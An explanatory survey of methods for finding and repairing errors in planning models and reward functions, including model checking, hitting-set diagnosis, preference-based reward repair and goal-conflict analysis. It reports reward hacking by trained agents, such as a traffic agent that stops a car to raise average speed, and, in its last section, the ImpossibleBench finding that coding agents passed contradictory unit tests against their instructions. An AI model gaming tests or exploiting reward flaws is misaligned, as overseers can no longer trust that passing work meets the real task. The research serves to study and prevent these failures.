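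They tested the method on a standard planning problem about cave diving. A diver uses one tank of oxygen for each swim and one for taking a photo. The property is that the diver never runs out of oxygen while underwater and away from the entrance. The goal is to photograph a certain location and get out of the water.

| What the search looked for | What it found |
|---|---|
| A broken property | The diver swims in with one tank and is stranded |
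| A broken property and a photo | The diver swims in with two tanks, takes the photo and is stranded |
| A broken property and the full goal, with actions allowed afterwards | The diver completes the task, dives again and is stranded |
| The same, with no actions after the goal | Nothing |

The last search was exhaustive, so no plan that stops at this goal can strand the diver. Shrinah and Eder treat the first three results as false alarms, but the second is a false alarm only because they already know that the goal should include returning to the surface. For somebody unsure whether the goal is right, the second result is the most useful in the table, because it shows what can happen if the goal omits the diver's return.

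They also measured how adding the goal to the search changed the number of states examined, using two artificial models with about a million states each. When an error lay closer to the start than the goal did, the constrained search examined more states than an ordinary one because it had to continue from the error to the goal. In a model with no error, Spin examined fewer states than usual because it could stop at the goal. MIPS-XXL examined more than usual once the goal was over three steps away, because it also had to keep track of the property. Adding the goal can therefore increase or reduce the number of states examined. The guarantee covers only one goal and one starting state at a time.

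Blocking actions after the goal removes only one kind of redundant plan. Suppose the parcel robot steps onto the wet floor, turns back and delivers the parcel by the dry route. This path breaks the property before reaching the goal, so it makes the formula false, although the trip to the wet floor serves no purpose. The model checker could return this path even if every plan without redundant steps were safe.

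### Searching near the best return

An agent trained on a reward may have no goal state at which to stop, so the search needs another way to exclude behaviour that training is unlikely to produce. It can use the return for this. The construction below is based on Shrinah and Eder's method, which they did not test on rewards.

Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π, and let J* be the highest return that any policy can achieve. The search looks for a policy that breaks the property and satisfies

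J(π) ≥ J* − ε.

The tolerance ε allows for imperfect learning. With ε = 0, the search considers only optimal policies. A larger ε also includes policies that an agent might learn if its training stopped a little short of the optimum.

In the parcel example, the wet route returns 7 and the dry route returns 5, so even a search with ε = 0 finds the wet route. The search now excludes the pointless detour unless ε is 4 or more, because the detour adds at least two actions to the dry route and so returns at most 3.

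A penalty *w* for the wet floor has to exceed 2 to make the dry route the only best one. At 2.1, the reward is technically correct, but the wet route is only 0.1 worse, and a slightly undertrained robot could easily end up taking it. A search with ε = 1 would catch this:

| Penalty *w* | Return of wet route | Return of dry route | Search with ε = 0 | Search with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | Finds wet route | Finds wet route |
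| 2 | 5 | 5 | Finds wet route | Finds wet route |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Finds nothing | Finds wet route |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |

In general, the penalty has to exceed 2 + ε. An engineer can calculate the threshold for other tasks by comparing the best return among behaviours that respect the property with the best among those that break it. If the task has few enough states to list, this requires only one extra fact in each state, recording whether the robot has broken the property yet. MIPS-XXL similarly converts a property into additional facts and effects.

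Uncertainty can raise the threshold considerably. Suppose the floor is wet only one day in ten, and the robot cannot tell in advance. The expected penalty for the short route is 0.1*w, so *w* must exceed 20 to make the dry route better. An author who calculated *w* for an always-wet floor might choose 3. The short route would then return 6.7 on average, and the robot would take it every day.

All of this assumes that the door is open in the model. If the door is locked, the search finds no wet route, whatever the penalty.

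### Driving rewards

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* applies some of these ideas to rewards before training. In its example of a faulty driving reward, a car loses points for waiting and for crashing, and a permanent obstacle blocks the only road. If the car loses 1 point per second of waiting and 50 points for a crash, it loses fewer points by crashing than by waiting longer than 50 seconds. The collision penalty may have looked large enough to a designer who never considered a permanent blockage.

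The paper uses the model checker UPPAAL to check whether the car has any path that avoids collisions and stays on the road, and whether any such path reaches the destination. In a left-turn scenario, the two checks together took less than 3 seconds. If the road and traffic leave no safe path, changing the reward won't help, because training can't produce impossible behaviour.

Another proposed check applies to the reward itself. Whenever the car is dangerously close to an obstacle, its weighted total of safety, comfort and progress rewards must be zero or less, so that progress can't make up for danger. The rule is reasonable, but a similar one would miss the error in the parcel reward. While the robot is crossing the wet floor, its total is −2, from the penalties for two actions, so the reward passes the check. The 10 points for delivery arrive one action later, so finding the error requires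 comparing whole trips.

The experiments also show that safety depends on the accuracy of the model. When the model rounded its numbers coarsely or read its sensors too rarely, the simulated car came closer to the obstacle than the safety threshold allowed, even though it took only actions that the model checker had approved.

### Why the search should be stronger than the agents tested

A designer could skip the search, train a small agent on the reward and watch what it does. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give a reason not to rely on this. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and an Atari game) and compared each with a reward that represented what the designer wanted. They then varied the agents' capability, mostly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks.

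Five of the nine flawed rewards led to policies that did poorly on the true reward. In four of these cases, performance on the true reward fell suddenly as the networks grew and the agents' behaviour changed. In one traffic task, the true aim was to reduce average commuting time, but the flawed reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Those with larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. This kept the highway traffic moving and raised the average speed, but left the passengers in the stopped car stuck.

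A designer who had tested only small networks would have seen a car merging normally. The study's models were small by current standards, and four of the nine flawed rewards led to no such harm, so the study doesn't show how often to expect the problem. It does show that good behaviour from a weak agent is poor evidence that a stronger one trained on the same reward will behave well. A search for "high average speed, and a car that never merges" could find the flaw before anyone trains a network large enough to exploit it.

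Nobody can exhaustively search a traffic simulation with continuous positions and speeds, but a planner can sample many possible futures and pick those that score well. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured what happens when such a planner optimises a reward that a neural network has learned from human preferences. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

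Bakshi and Bose's tasks included two simulated walking robots and a robot arm that opens drawers and slides plates. A network they call the scorer learned a reward from pairs of short clips labelled to show which was better. At each time step, the planner generated 256 sequences of 20 actions by varying the actions of a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. It scored the sequences, averaged them with weights that favoured high scores, and executed the first action of the average. Lowering a setting called the temperature made the weights favour high scores more strongly, and Bakshi and Bose call search at a low temperature "hard search". In the main experiments, the planner used the true simulator, so it always predicted the consequences of actions correctly. They could therefore attribute failures to the scorer by comparing it with a perfect one.

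The results for the drawer task were:

| Method | True return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no search | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search on the true reward | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search, scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| Hard search, scorer trained on 300 human labels | 216 | 0 of 20 |

Designers usually check a scorer by its held-out accuracy, which is how often it matches labels it wasn't trained on. The scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88. But on the sequences the planner proposed, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns, so they barely separated good sequences from bad ones. The scorer trained on human labels had the highest accuracy in the study, 0.97, but the planner using it never opened the drawer.

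Further tests suggested that the trouble with the human labels came from 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. Excluding these pairs raises the scorer's measured accuracy, but a planner needs close comparisons to choose between small variations on the same movement.

Bakshi and Bose also prove a limit on how far search can amplify a scorer's errors. Let σ be the spread of the errors across the proposed sequences, and let *s* measure how far the planner departs from weighting them all equally. The true gain from searching can fall short of the predicted gain by as much as σ*s*. If the planner divides its weight equally among the best *k* of *N* sequences, then

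s = √(N/k − 1).

*s* is about 1.7 when the search keeps the best 64 of 256, and about 16 when it keeps only the single best. A scorer that is safe for a less selective search can therefore be useless for a more selective one.

On a window-opening task, search improved the true return with every number of labels tried. The experiments were small and used simulated robots, with 10 to 20 runs for most results and human labels from only the two authors. They tested planners, not policies trained on the same scorers, so it is plausible but untested that a trained policy would exploit the same errors. Still, they are direct evidence that searching against a learned reward can expose faults that the standard accuracy check misses. An engineer could run the same search before training and check whether the drawer opens.

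The counterexamples also help with repairs. Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on movements that the planner had produced. With hard search, the true return rose from 504 to 834, and the drawer opened in 8 of 10 runs. When they also penalised disagreement among five scorers, the return reached 975 and the drawer opened in every run. Cesta and colleagues describe a similar loop for domain models, in which engineers find an undesirable plan, correct the model and search again until the model checker finds no more.

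### Somebody has to state the property

Most of these searches look for violations of a property that someone has already written, and the parcel author has no reason to write one about a floor behind a locked door. This is a serious objection, and none of the methods above fully overcomes it.

In the simplest cases, however, the author doesn't need a property. If a planner maximises the parcel reward in a model with an open door, it returns the wet route, and the author only has to read the plan to see the problem. This works less well when the plan has hundreds of steps or the unwanted behaviour is only the second best.

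Other people can also supply properties. Flight rules exist before anyone writes a particular planning model, and the manager of an office building could have a standing rule that robots keep off wet floors. The parcel author's mistake about the door would not affect that rule. But standing rules cover familiar hazards, and an unusual task may have others that nobody has listed.

A program could also generate candidates, like the Linköping tool that flags facts no action can restore. It could list every fact that is true at the start, that some action can make false and that the goal doesn't mention, then search for a high-return behaviour that makes that fact false. For the parcel robot, the results might include "battery full" as well as "floor untouched". This is again a construction, and in a large model the list could be long, with mostly harmless entries. As with the Linköping tool,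 the program can check only facts that are in the model, so the model would have to include the floor.

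## Can examples of good and bad behaviour locate the faulty part?

A search can show an engineer that the parcel robot will cross the wet floor, but the engineer still has to work out what to change. Planning researchers have automated this step for domain models. Their tools take a faulty model and example plans, each labelled positive if the correct model must accept it or negative if the correct model must reject it. The tools then look for the smallest set of changes that makes the faulty model classify every example correctly.

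*Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) compares positive plans to the test cases programmers use for debugging. It treats repair as diagnosis, in which an engineer looks for the smallest set of broken parts that would explain why a machine failed. Here the parts are preconditions and effects. The first tool used only positive plans, and *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) extended it to negative ones.

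### Conflicts and hitting sets

The method uses three concepts:

- An **atomic repair** adds or removes one precondition or effect of one action.
- A **conflict** is a set of atomic repairs of which the model needs at least one, because otherwise some example comes out wrong.
- A **hitting set** contains at least one repair from every conflict. A minimum hitting set does this with as few repairs as possible.

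The tool doesn't need to know all the conflicts in advance. It discovers them in a loop:

1. Find a minimum hitting set for the conflicts discovered so far. At the start there are none, so the set is empty.
2. Apply these repairs to the original model and run all the example plans.
3. If every plan comes out right, stop.
4. Otherwise, work out new conflicts from the plans that came out wrong, and go back to step 1.

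Any successful repair must hit every conflict, including those the tool hasn't found yet. A minimum hitting set for the conflicts found so far therefore can't be larger than the smallest successful repair, so the first such set that works is as small as possible.

In the Blocksworld model where "pick-up" lacks the precondition "clear", suppose block B is on block A. The negative plan is to pick up A immediately. The positive plan is to take B off, put it down and pick up A. To keep the example short, we assume the tool can only add preconditions to "pick-up" that are facts about the block being picked up.

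In the first round, the tool changes nothing. The positive plan works, but so does the negative one. "Pick-up" already requires the block to be on the table and the hand to be empty. The tool could prevent the negative plan by also requiring the block to be clear, or by requiring the hand to be holding it already, since neither is true of A at the start. These two repairs form the first conflict.

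Either repair alone is a minimum hitting set, so the tool chooses arbitrarily. Suppose it chooses "already holding". The negative plan now fails, as it should, but so does the positive plan, because the arm isn't already holding A when it tries to pick A up. The tool could make the positive plan work by changing an earlier action to leave A in the hand, for example by having "take B off A" leave both blocks there. It therefore records a conditional conflict, meaning that any hitting set that contains "already holding" must also contain this second repair.

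"Already holding" now requires two repairs and "clear" only one, so the tool selects "clear". The model then gives the correct result for both plans, and the tool stops. It needed both examples because the faulty model already accepts the positive plan.

Finding the smallest repair can be slow. Lin and colleagues prove that deciding whether *k* repairs are enough is NP-complete for grounded models (models without variables), even if all the examples are negative. A computer can check a proposed repair quickly, but no known method finds the smallest one quickly in every case. The problem is at least as hard for models with variables.

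### Results on planning models

To test the 2025 tool, Lin and colleagues damaged 15 standard planning domains at random. In each domain, they picked 20% of the actions and made them too permissive, for example by deleting a precondition. They then picked 20% again and made those too strict, for example by adding a precondition. They used a planner to find example plans that were valid in the original domain but not in the damaged one, or the other way round. Because the tool chooses arbitrarily between equally small repairs, they ran it five times per domain.

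They measured precision, the share of proposed repairs that undid an inserted error, and recall, the share of inserted errors that the repairs undid. Averaged over the 15 domains, their figures give:

| Examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative plans | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Positive plans only | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Lin and colleagues write that negative plans led to higher precision in more than half of the domains, but their table shows higher precision in only 5 domains, the same in 3 and lower in 7. They attribute the lower scores to the tool's arbitrary choices.

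Adding negative plans raised recall in 14 domains and left it unchanged in the other. Some of this gain was inevitable, since about half of the inserted errors were permissive ones, which positive plans miss. Without negative plans, recall did not exceed 0.50 in any domain.

Lin and colleagues also introduced errors into three domains by hand, imitating mistakes that occur in robotics. In Blocksworld, they removed "clear" from the preconditions of three actions, a larger version of the error in the example above. With negative plans, the tool found every error in all three domains and proposed no unnecessary repairs. With positive plans alone, it found no errors in two domains, including Blocksworld, and had a recall of 0.30 in the third.

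The tool is fast enough for practical use. It repaired almost all the randomly damaged domains within 100 seconds, and many in under 10. *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) reports a different method that substantially outperforms an earlier solver on example plans that contain variables.

### Why the smallest repair may be wrong

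In the random tests, more than half of the errors remained after repair, even though a repaired model is consistent with every example. The domains had between 5 and 182 example plans each, and examples can't reveal an error that affects none of them. Even when an example exposes an error, the smallest repair may not be the right one.

*A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) gives an example of a faulty collection of logical statements that implies something it shouldn't. Its user can fix this by deleting statement 1, statement 2, or statements 5 and 7 together, and none of these fixes includes an unnecessary deletion. A tool that minimises the number of changes would never propose deleting 5 and 7, even if those were the statements at fault.

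Bercher and colleagues say that how to choose between possible repairs is an important question that researchers have neglected. They also warn that a repair that makes a model accept one plan can make it reject others. Comparing all the plans the model allows before and after the repair would reveal this, but that comparison can be very hard to compute.

The diagnosis tool ignores the names in the file. "Clear" and "pick-up" mean something to a person, but the tool would work the same way if they were called "p17" and "a3". *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tested language models on repairing 12 of the randomly damaged domains. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. The diagnosis tool scored 0.49, while the best language model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87 when given only the faulty file, without example plans.

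However, GLM 5.2's repairs satisfied only 82% of the example plans on average, and 6% in one domain, whereas the diagnosis tool satisfies all of them by design. Showing language models the plans raised the best average to 92%. The original domains are public, so the models may have reproduced some of the answers from their training data. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest having a language model rank the plausible repairs while a diagnosis tool guarantees that the result agrees with the examples, but they haven't built this combination yet.

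### Diagnosing the parcel reward

Lin and colleagues' method could be extended to objectives by replacing preconditions and effects with reward terms and constraints. An atomic repair would add a term, remove one or change its weight. They did not test the extension described here.

In the parcel example, the bad behaviour is the short trip through the door and along a wet corridor, and the good behaviour is the long, dry trip. A successful repair must make the long trip score higher. Changing the delivery reward can't do this, because both trips deliver the parcel. At least four other single changes can:

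| Change to the reward | Short trip, wet corridor | Long trip | Short trip, dry corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| −3 for crossing a wet floor | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| −3 for using this corridor | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| −3 for using this door | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| +1 per action instead of −1 | 13 | 15 | 13 |

The four repairs form a conflict, and each is a minimum hitting set. The last repair is absurd because it rewards the robot for wandering around the building, but it fits both examples. "Avoid wet floors" and "avoid this corridor" explain the examples equally well because the only wet floor in the examples is in this corridor.

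The last column shows which further example would help. Suppose the author sees the short trip when the corridor is dry and prefers it to the long trip. Only the wet-floor penalty is consistent with that preference, so this one answer rules out the other three repairs. If the author still prefers the long trip, the wet-floor penalty is not enough on its own. Perhaps there is another reason to avoid the corridor, such as people sleeping in a room beside it.

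All this assumes that the list of terms the tool can add includes the wet floor. If the list contains only places, the tool will penalise the corridor or the door, and no question about those places will lead it to the right answer.

Diagnosing a reward is also harder in some ways than diagnosing a domain model. Lin and colleagues require each negative plan to come with the position of the first action that should fail. They consider this reasonable for robots, because when a robot can't pick up an object, it is clear which action failed. No action fails on the wet trip, so the author has to say which part was wrong. Pointing to the step onto the wet floor would rule out the door as the source of the error, but not the corridor.

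The examples show that the penalty's weight must be more than 2, but not whether it should be 3 or 300. A repair also changes which behaviour scores best overall. If the robot can reach the desk through a second wet corridor in 4 actions, penalising only the first corridor makes it take the second, for a return of 6. The engineer therefore has to search again after each repair and add any new bad trip to the examples.

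### Choosing the next example

A tool could keep every repair that fits the examples and ask about a case where those repairs give different results. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) tested this idea on 24 simulated devices. Each device has two stages, and each stage accepts or rejects combinations of four on/off settings according to a hidden rule. A controller starts with a wrong rule, observes six outcomes for each stage and keeps all the simple rules that fit them. It can then try a combination, run a test at a cost, or use a backup that always works but has a cost of 8.

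In one case, which Hwang and Won chose as an illustration, 20 rules remained for the first stage and 9 for the second. A controller that relied only on the one rule proposed by a language model used the backup, at a cost of 8. A controller that gave that rule extra weight but kept the others tested a setting on the second stage, at a cost of 1. The device accepted the setting, which left 5 rules and made a lower-cost combination worth trying, for a total cost of 4.25. A controller that gave all the rules equal weight had a still lower total cost of 3.25, with no test.

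Before any testing, keeping the alternatives reduced costs across all the devices by only 2.14% compared with trusting the language model's rule. Tests helped when they were cheap, but setup costs could cancel the benefit.

Their rule for deciding when to test would also work for the parcel author. If the same choice is best whatever a test shows, the test isn't worth running. The author needs to be asked about the dry corridor, because the answer changes the robot's route, but not about a wet floor in a basement that the robot can't enter.

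An author who knows why the trip was bad can state a general rule instead of giving examples. Sheng and Bercher (2026) point out in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* that no finite list of plans can express a rule such as "whenever action *a* occurs, action *b* eventually follows". They define repair problems in which a temporal logic formula describes the plans that a model must accept or reject. Requiring every plan to satisfy such a formula makes repair PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

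### Correcting rewards from feedback

No published work appears to test hitting-set diagnosis on reward functions. The closest method is Reward Repair, which *Model, Data and Reward Repair* (Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, 2018) defines as finding the smallest change to a reward that makes the optimal policy obey a given logical rule. Because the method starts from a rule rather than from examples, somebody must already know what was wrong.

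Their method assumes that, when each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a trip is proportional to e raised to the power of its return. The wet route is therefore e⁷/e⁵ ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the dry one. To find the closest set of probabilities that satisfies the rule, the method multiplies the probability of each trip that breaks the rule by e^(−λ), then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The ratio becomes e^(7−λ)/e⁵, so λ has the same effect as a penalty for the wet floor, and the dry route becomes the more likely one once λ exceeds 2.

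Finally, the method uses these probabilities to estimate a new reward, with new weights on the same features. This step would fail for the parcel robot, whose reward has only two features, deliveries and actions. Reweighting them could favour the long route only by rewarding the robot for every action. The author would first have to add the floor as a feature.

For language models, *IR³* (2026) splits an estimated reward into a "clean" part and a "hacking" part. It then proposes changes much like the atomic repairs above, such as dropping the hacking part, penalising it or capping it.

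Other methods start from feedback on behaviour. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, which trains an agent for a while and then shows a user its highest-scoring behaviour. The user marks a bad stretch and explains what was wrong by naming a feature, some actions or a simple rule. ITERS keeps the named element fixed and randomises everything else to produce 10,000 variations. A neural network learns to recognise the unwanted behaviour from these variations, and its output becomes a penalty in the next round of training.

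The explanation can resolve the ambiguity in the parcel example. If the user marks the crossing and names "wet floor", the variations contain wet floors all over the building, and the network learns to penalise wet floors. If the user instead names the robot's position, the network learns to penalise the corridor.

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks. In the simplest, the reward penalised steps forward but not turns, so the agent kept turning on the spot and never reached its goal. ITERS corrected this after users marked an average of 3 stretches of behaviour. Limiting deliveries in a stock-management task took about 4, and reducing lane changes on a simulated highway took about 123. The users were programs that always marked the right behaviour and gave the right explanation, so the results don't show whether people would do the same.

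*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method with weaker requirements, Preference-Based Reward Repair. The method trains a policy on the faulty reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. A person says which behaviour in each pair is better. A neural network then learns a correction *g*, which the method adds to the original reward at each step.

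In the parcel example, the person would prefer the dry trip. The correction could raise the score of the dry trip by more than 2 or lower the score of the wet trip by more than 2. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recognise that the comparison doesn't determine which, and they train *g* to meet three aims:

- The corrected reward should rank each pair as the person did.
- Where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly, *g* should stay close to zero for both behaviours.
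- Where the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, *g* should stay close to zero for the preferred behaviour.

The third aim makes *g* lower the wet trip's score instead of raising the dry trip's. This is based on the assumption that faulty rewards are usually too generous. In case that assumption is wrong, the method relaxes the last two aims as training goes on. Lowering a score also seems safer, since a bonus for the dry route is something the robot could collect repeatedly.

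They tested the method on four tasks with known reward hacking, three of which (traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose) also appear in Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's study of misspecified rewards. On all four, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. After two rounds of corrections, it was well ahead on every task except traffic. When they removed the last two aims, performance became less stable, and the corrected reward overvalued the reference policy's mistakes.

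The choice of comparisons mattered too. Cao and colleagues' residual reward modelling also learns a correction from preferences, but it compares behaviours whose predicted ranking is least certain and does not use a reference policy. It did worse in these tests, even with many preferences.

The evidence comes from three training runs per method, and the preferences were simulated from the true reward. On the glucose task, training for longer on the corrected reward eventually made the policy worse, so some of the fault remained. The correction is also a neural network, so an author can't read it to find out whether it penalises wet floors or the corridor. They would have to test it on a trip through the corridor when the floor is dry.

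## How can goals and constraints that conflict be found?

Most of the errors so far let an agent do things the author didn't want, but an author can also set requirements that no agent could meet together. Suppose the parcel author finds out that the door is open and writes three demands. The robot must deliver the parcel, take at most 4 actions, and stay off the wet floor.

| Behaviour | Delivers | At most 4 actions | Stays dry |
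|---|---|---|---|
| Short route (3 actions) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long route (5 actions) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Staying put | No | Yes | Yes |

The robot can meet any two of the three demands, but not all of them. Planning researchers call such a set of goals a minimal unsolvable goal subset. No plan achieves every goal in the set, but removing any one makes the rest achievable.

A planner given all three as hard goals finds no plan. The author then knows something is wrong, but not whether the model contains a mistake or the demands conflict.

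### Changing the problem until a plan exists

One way to explain the failure is to find a small change that would make a plan possible. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) looks for such changes to the starting state and calls them excuses. A household robot that can't tidy the kitchen might report that it could if the kitchen door were unlocked. An excuse may add objects, such as a spare key, but it may not change any fact that could directly make the goal true. This rules out the trivial excuse that the kitchen is already tidy.

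Some excuses are better than others. In one example, a robot's goal is to enter room 1, but door 1 is locked and its key is in room 2, behind door 2, which is also locked. "If door 1 were unlocked" and "if door 2 were unlocked" are both excuses, but the second is better because the robot could then fetch the key and unlock door 1.

Göbelbecker and colleagues use an ordinary planner to find excuses by giving it extra actions that change the starting state. The planner can use these only before its first normal action. They carry such high penalties that an optimal planner chooses the set of changes with the lowest total penalty. To test the method, they deleted facts and objects from standard planning problems. A fast planner usually found an excuse within seconds, though one storage problem took nearly 13 minutes.

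An excuse could expose the parcel author's original mistake. In a model where the door is locked, the only route takes 5 actions, so a limit of 4 leaves no plan. The excuse would be "if the door were unlocked", which gives the author a reason to check the door. Without the limit, the planner finds the 5-action route, so nobody looks for an excuse.

Changing the starting state doesn't fix an action that is wrong. *A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects* (Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot bartender whose "clean glass" action lacks the effect that the glass becomes clean. Starting with a clean glass helps only until the robot uses it. The paper's method lets the planner add missing effects to actions as it builds a plan, with a penalty for each addition. Unlike the hitting-set repair of Lin and colleagues, it needs no example plans.

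Gragera and colleagues deleted between one and four effects from models in seven domains, producing 278 unsolvable problems. An optimal planner found repairs for 55% of them within 30 minutes, and a faster, non-optimal planner found repairs for 90%. In a satellite domain, all the optimal planner's repairs were correct. In a gold-mining domain with a single goal, the lowest-penalty repair was often to make some action achieve the goal directly, despite an extra penalty for doing so. Precision there was 0.30 with one deleted effect and 0.10 with more. They also warn that a repair based on one problem may not suit others.

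Both methods assume that the goals are right and that a plan should exist. The three parcel demands conflict in an accurate model, so a repair that made them achievable together would make the model inaccurate. For example, the repair might add drying the floor as an effect of walking down the corridor.

*Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems*, by Welt, Lodemann and colleagues, describes a quick test that can sometimes tell the two situations apart. The test removes everything from the model except the facts that the goals mention. If there is still no plan, removing other facts can't help, and the problem lies in the goals or in how actions affect them. The parcel demands would pass this test because, without locations in the model, the robot can put the parcel on the desk immediately. The conflict appears only when the model includes the map.

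### Finding the smallest conflicts

Oversubscription planning deals with problems in which a limited resource, such as time or fuel, makes it impossible to achieve every goal. The usual approach gives each goal a value and has the planner maximise the total, but people often find it hard to say what each goal is worth. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, work out which goals exclude which others, so a user can see the conflicts before deciding what to give up. A first user study by Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, indicated that people find this information useful when they revise their goals.

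The program explores every state it can reach within the budget and records the largest combinations of goals achieved together. The minimal unsolvable subsets follow from these combinations. The parcel robot can achieve any two of its three goals but not all three, so the only minimal unsolvable subset is the full set. If a task has several such subsets, the author has to drop at least one goal from each, and choosing which goals to drop is another hitting-set problem.

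In this work the budget is normally fixed. With a budget of 4 actions, the program would report that delivery conflicts with a dry floor. To make the limit negotiable, the author could add a fact such as "on time", which is true at the start until the fifth action deletes it. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to properties in temporal logic, which can express rules about the whole route.

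### Conflicts near a learned policy

Exploring every reachable state is feasible only for fairly small problems. In *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations*, Eifler, Fišer and colleagues (2024) therefore search only among plans that stay close to a learned policy. They use neural networks that are trained once on a domain and can then choose actions in any problem from that domain.

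A plan's distance from the policy can be measured in two ways. One counts the steps at which the plan departs from the policy's top choice. The other takes the largest gap, at any step, between the probabilities the policy gives to its top choice and to the plan's action. The user limits this distance by setting a radius. A larger radius includes more plans and takes longer to search.

The tests covered 12 domains, including one based on unloading aircraft parts at Airbus. The budgets were 50% or 75% of the cost of the best known plan for achieving everything. The results for finding conflicts, with 30 minutes per problem, were mixed:

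- With up to three departures from the policy, the search finished at least as many problems as the exact method in every domain.
- On problems small enough for the exact method, an ordinary search with a time limit approached the right answer faster in 9 of the 12 domains.
- On larger problems, counting departures did better. In four domains, it showed more than twice as large a share of goal combinations to be achievable as the ordinary search did.

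The search can report a conflict that doesn't exist, because a plan that achieves the goals together may lie outside the search radius. But it never reports that conflicting goals are compatible, because every plan it finds is valid.

The parcel robot shows how this could mislead someone. Suppose its policy always takes the short route. A search with a radius of zero can follow the policy and stop at any point, so it finds that the robot can stay put or deliver by the wet route. The search would therefore show that delivery and a dry floor conflict even without the time limit, and the author might give up on a dry floor when loosening the time limit would have been enough. With a radius of one, the search could depart from the policy once, to start down the long route. If the policy then continued along that route, the search would find that the conflict involves all three demands.

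The false conflict still contains some information about the agent, since this policy never meets its demands together. Eifler and colleagues suggest using their method to explain a policy's trade-offs, but leave this to future work. They trained their policies on ordinary planning problems without budgets, so the experiments don't test whether the method can find errors in a reward.

### Why a reward hides the conflict

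A planner finds no plan when hard goals conflict, but a reward function always has a best policy, at least in a discounted task with finitely many states and actions. Suppose the author expresses the three demands as a reward. The robot still earns 10 for delivery and loses 1 per action, and the author adds separate penalties for touching the wet floor and for taking more than 4 actions.

| Wet penalty | Late penalty | Short route | Long route | Staying put | What the best policy gives up |
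|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | Arriving on time |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | A dry floor |
| 8 | 6 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Delivery |

Training would run normally in all three cases, and the author couldn't tell from the result that the demands conflict. An author who notices late deliveries will probably raise the late penalty, find wet footprints, and then raise the wet penalty. The driving researchers tuned their rewards in much the same way until the car behaved well. Tuning can't succeed here, because no behaviour meets all three demands.

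An author often wants a reward to trade one demand against another. But if the author doesn't know that two demands conflict, the weights determine by accident which one gives way. This can happen even in a system that doesn't learn. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* that an oversubscription planner itself selects which goals to pursue, based on costs and constraints.

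The author could avoid this by listing the demands separately and checking them for conflicts before combining them into a single number. When outcomes are uncertain, each demand would also need a minimum probability. If the floor on the short route is wet one day in ten and the robot can't tell in advance, it will stay dry on 90% of trips by that route. If it must always deliver within 4 actions, it can therefore meet a demand to stay dry on 90% of trips, but not on 95%.

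### Tests that contradict the task

A coding agent often has two descriptions of its task: written instructions and unit tests, which run the code and check its output. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately made the two contradict each other to see which one agents would follow.

The researchers built the benchmark from programming puzzles and from bug-fixing tasks in real software projects. A language model altered the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, for example by requiring f(2) to be 5 when the instructions imply 4. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one, so f(2) must be both 4 and 5. For the bug-fixing tasks, the researchers checked that the original correct solution failed the altered tests, and discarded tasks where it passed. The benchmark has 103 puzzles and 349 bug-fixing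 tasks, each in both versions.

The instructions told agents to put the written task first and to stop if the tests were wrong. Any agent that passed must therefore have violated the written task, which the researchers counted as cheating. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, gave these results:

| Tasks and setting | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes, one-off | 76% |
| Bug fixes, conflicting | 54% |
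| Bug fixes, conflicting, with an option to flag the task and stop | 9% |
| Puzzles, one-off | 2.9% |
| Puzzles, conflicting, loose instructions | 92% |
| Puzzles, conflicting, strict instructions | 1% |

The option to flag a task gives an agent something like a planner's "no plan" result. It reduced cheating by another OpenAI model, o3, from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. These models all date from 2025, so the rates don't describe current models.

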